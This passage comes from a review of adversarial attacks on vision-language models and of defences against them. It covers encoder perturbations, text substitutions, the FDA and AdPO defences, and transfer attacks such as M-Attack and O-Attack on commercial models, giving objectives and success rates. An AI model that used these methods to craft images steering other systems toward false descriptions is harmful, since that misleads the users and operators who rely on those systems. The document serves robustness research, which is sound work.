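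InstructBLIP has the same language model as LLaVA-1.5 but kept more than half of its VQAv2 score. The difference must therefore come from the encoder, the connector, the training or how well the adversarial pattern fits each model. The attack changed nearly all the captions from InstructBLIP and Qwen2.5-VL, so they didn't keep their scores by resisting it. A caption depends entirely on the image, but the answer to a question can often be guessed from its wording, and much of the remaining VQAv2 score probably comes from such guesses.

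The pattern also works across language models. One pattern computed on EVA-CLIP changed 99.1% of InstructBLIP's captions and 97.7% of those from MiniGPT-4, which connects the same encoder to Llama 2. Kim and colleagues' older baseline attacks the encoder's final output instead of its middle layers. It lowered LLaVA-1.5's VQAv2 score only to 72.1, so testing with that attack alone would have made LLaVA-1.5 look robust.

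Saving the altered image as a JPEG at quality 90 reduced the share of changed captions from 95.3% to 49.1% for LLaVA-1.5, but only from 98.7% to 94.2% for Qwen2.5-VL. Kim and colleagues had not adapted the pattern to compression, and a pattern that is adapted may remove even the gain for LLaVA-1.5.

### Attacks and defences that involve the text

An attacker may also be able to change the text. Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, attacked CLIP's class texts by replacing words with similar ones. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 79.7% on CIFAR-10's ten classes, and from 59.2% to 13.7% on ImageNet's thousand. Adversarial training on images alone barely helped on ImageNet, where TeCoA reached 15.8%. Training on both altered images and altered texts reached 41.3% against the text attack, and 30.0% when the attacker changed both image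 and text. However, the attack mostly replaces the class name itself, so the new text may describe something else. It also requires control over the list of classes, which the operator of an image classifier normally writes.

Tian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, keep the attack on the image and change how the model uses the text. Function words such as "the" and "of" say little about a picture, and Tian and colleagues suspect that this makes them easy targets, since a perturbation can match them to almost anything. They studied models with a fusion encoder, in which each word of a text attends to the patches of the image. Their method, function-word de-attention (FDA), calculates this attention twice, once for the whole text and once for the function words alone, and subtracts the second result:

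$$\hat{A} = \min\big(A - G(\tilde{A}_t),\; A - G(\tilde{A}_v)\big).$$

Here $A$ is the ordinary attention output. $\tilde{A}_t$ is the function-word output with weights normalised over the image patches, $\tilde{A}_v$ is the function-word output with weights normalised over the words, and $G$ controls how much to subtract. FDA applies this subtraction in the first two fusion layers and adds no parameters, though the model still needs ordinary fine-tuning.

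The main test was retrieval, finding the image that belongs to a caption or the reverse. The attacks were targeted, so they succeeded only if the model retrieved the attacker's chosen item. FDA reduced attack success by a relative 18% on ALBEF, 13% on TCL and 53% on BLIP, averaged over three attacks of very different strength. It lowered clean performance by less than one percentage point. One of the attacks is adaptive and leaves function words out of the text while computing the perturbation. The table gives success rates for finding images from captions on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, at 4/255.

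| Model | APGD, no defence | APGD, with FDA | Adaptive APGD, no defence | Adaptive APGD, with FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 16.1% | 13.7% | 80.9% | 75.8% |
| TCL | 81.1% | 58.6% | 81.6% | 86.2% |
| BLIP | 86.4% | 28.4% | 71.3% | 60.6% |

An attacker would choose whichever attack works best, and against that attack the FDA defence lowers the success rate from 80.9% to 75.8% for ALBEF and from 86.4% to 60.6% for BLIP, but raises it from 81.6% to 86.2% for TCL. The improvement for BLIP is worthwhile, but much smaller than the drop to 28.4% under ordinary APGD suggests. Ordinary APGD can be a weak attack here, since leaving out the function words made it five times as successful against ALBEF even without the defence.

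FDA also appears to prevent location errors in visual grounding, where the model has to find the object that a phrase describes. It cut the attack success rate on ALBEF by more than 90%, but that rate was at most about 12% on the undefended model.

Tian and colleagues tested FDA against untargeted attacks by adding it to adversarially trained models. For BLIP at a perturbation limit of 4/255, the average APGD success rate was 78.7% with FARE alone and 76.1% with FARE and FDA. Preventing attacks from matching an image to one chosen text apparently does little to keep it matched to the correct text.

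### Training on preferred and rejected descriptions

FARE trains the vision encoder without using the language model. Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *AdPO*, also change only the encoder, but they train it through the language model's answers. They adapt direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model to favour one of two answers. The model itself supplies the pair. It describes a clean image $x$, which gives the preferred answer $y_w$, and then describes an attacked copy $x'$, which gives the rejected answer $y_l$. With $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the original and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, the first part of the loss is

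$$L_{\text{PIO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x')}\Big).$$

This rewards good descriptions of clean images and discourages the errors that attacks cause, but it never asks for a good description of an attacked image. The second part does:

$$L_{\text{AIO}} = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t ,$$

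where $p_t$ is the probability of the $t$-th token of $y_w$ given the attacked image, and sg means that training treats the weight as a constant. In ordinary fine-tuning, the gradient contains a factor $1/p_t$, so a token with a probability of 1% has a hundred times the weight of a certain one. Multiplying by $p_t$ cancels this factor and keeps a few unlikely tokens from dominating the training.

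Liu and colleagues trained the encoder with a language model of 450 million parameters to save computation, then moved it to LLaVA-1.5 7B. FARE and AdPO both used unlabelled ImageNet photographs and a budget of 2/255. Each cell gives the clean score, then the scores under attack at 2/255 and 4/255.

| Encoder | COCO captions | TextVQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 / 4.0 / 3.1 | 37.1 / 0.5 / 0.0 | 74.5 / 2.9 / 0.0 |
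| FARE | 109.9 / 53.6 / 31.0 | 31.9 / 14.7 / 9.1 | 71.7 / 34.9 / 23.0 |
| AdPO | 115.3 / 68.9 / 47.6 | 35.5 / 24.2 / 17.6 | 73.6 / 52.3 / 37.6 |

AdPO loses almost no clean performance, and on captioning under 4/255 attacks it keeps about 50% more of its performance than FARE. Both methods use the same training images and budget, so if the comparison is fair, this is good evidence that a training signal from language makes the encoder more robust.

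Liu and colleagues may not have tested AdPO and FARE with the same attack. Their COCO and VQAv2 scores for CLIP and FARE are identical to those that Schlarmann and colleagues published in 2024, so they probably copied them. For their own attack, they cite Schlarmann and Hein's 2023 method, which proved much weaker against OpenFlamingo than the 2024 attack. But they also adopted the 2024 practice of dropping images once an attack has succeeded, so it is unclear how similar the two evaluations are. Running the same attack on both encoders would make the scores comparable. In a separate test with 10,000 APGD steps at 4/255, attempts to force an exact sentence succeeded 3 times in 100 with FARE and never with AdPO.

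### Transfer to commercial models

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the weights of their main models, so outsiders mostly test them with transfer attacks. The attacker picks a target photograph $x_t$ and perturbs the source image until several public encoders $f_1, \dots, f_M$ give the two similar features:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \sum_{m=1}^{M} D_m\big(f_m(x+\delta),\, f_m(x_t)\big).$$

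The attack succeeds if the commercial model then describes the target photograph. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced M-Attack, which matches local regions of the two images, and reported success rates above 90% on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

M-Attack works less well on newer models, but attacks have improved too. Nie, Zhang and colleagues' *One Attack to Fool Them All* (September 2026) compared M-Attack with their own O-Attack, using the same three CLIP encoders for both.

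| Model | M-Attack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 42.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 38.2% | 80.9% |
| Average of ten commercial models | 36.2% | 77.1% |

Earlier attacks usually matched only the final output of the public encoders. Nie and colleagues compared the internal features of CLIP models with those of two open vision-language models and found that the closest match was sometimes in a layer shortly before the last. O-Attack therefore matches several late layers. It also randomly switches off parts of the encoders during the search and penalises perturbations that work on some encoders but not on others.

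These percentages depend heavily on what counts as success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (May 2026) reports results under a strict criterion, a similarity score of at least 0.9. Under this criterion, M-Attack succeeded on 0.3% of images with GPT-5.4, about a hundredth of the rate Nie and colleagues measured for the same attack and model. The paper's own attack succeeded on 3.8% with GPT-5.4, 12.1% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.0% with Gemini 3 Flash. An attack that fails by this criterion can still make the model describe the image incorrectly, because a wrong description doesn't have to match the target closely.

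Newer model versions aren't necessarily safer. In another test, *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (May 2026) reports 69.2% success on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. An attacker also may not need a new perturbation for each image. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (January 2026) describes the first universal perturbations that steer commercial models towards a chosen target.

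Companies replace their models faster than researchers can test them. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, October 2026) already lists GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash as widely deployed. Its attack matches groups of patches as well as whole images, and varies brightness and colour balance during the search so that the perturbation depends less on any one encoder. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026) shows examples in which Gemini 3.5, a GPT model and a Claude model all described an altered image of a panda as a dog, and an altered image of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the attack succeeds.

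Transfer results can't be used to rank the commercial models by robustness, because a model whose encoder resembles CLIP will look weaker than one with an unusual encoder, even if a white-box attack would defeat both.

Longer reasoning is the most direct way for the language model to contribute to robustness, but so far it hasn't helped reliably. The extra reasoning starts from the same corrupted embedding. Nie and colleagues found that raising a model's reasoning effort sometimes made O-Attack more effective. Under the May study's strict criterion, switching to the thinking mode changed attack success from 3.8% to 3.3% on GPT-5.4, from 12.1% to 15.0% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 4.0% to 4.6% on Gemini 3 Flash.
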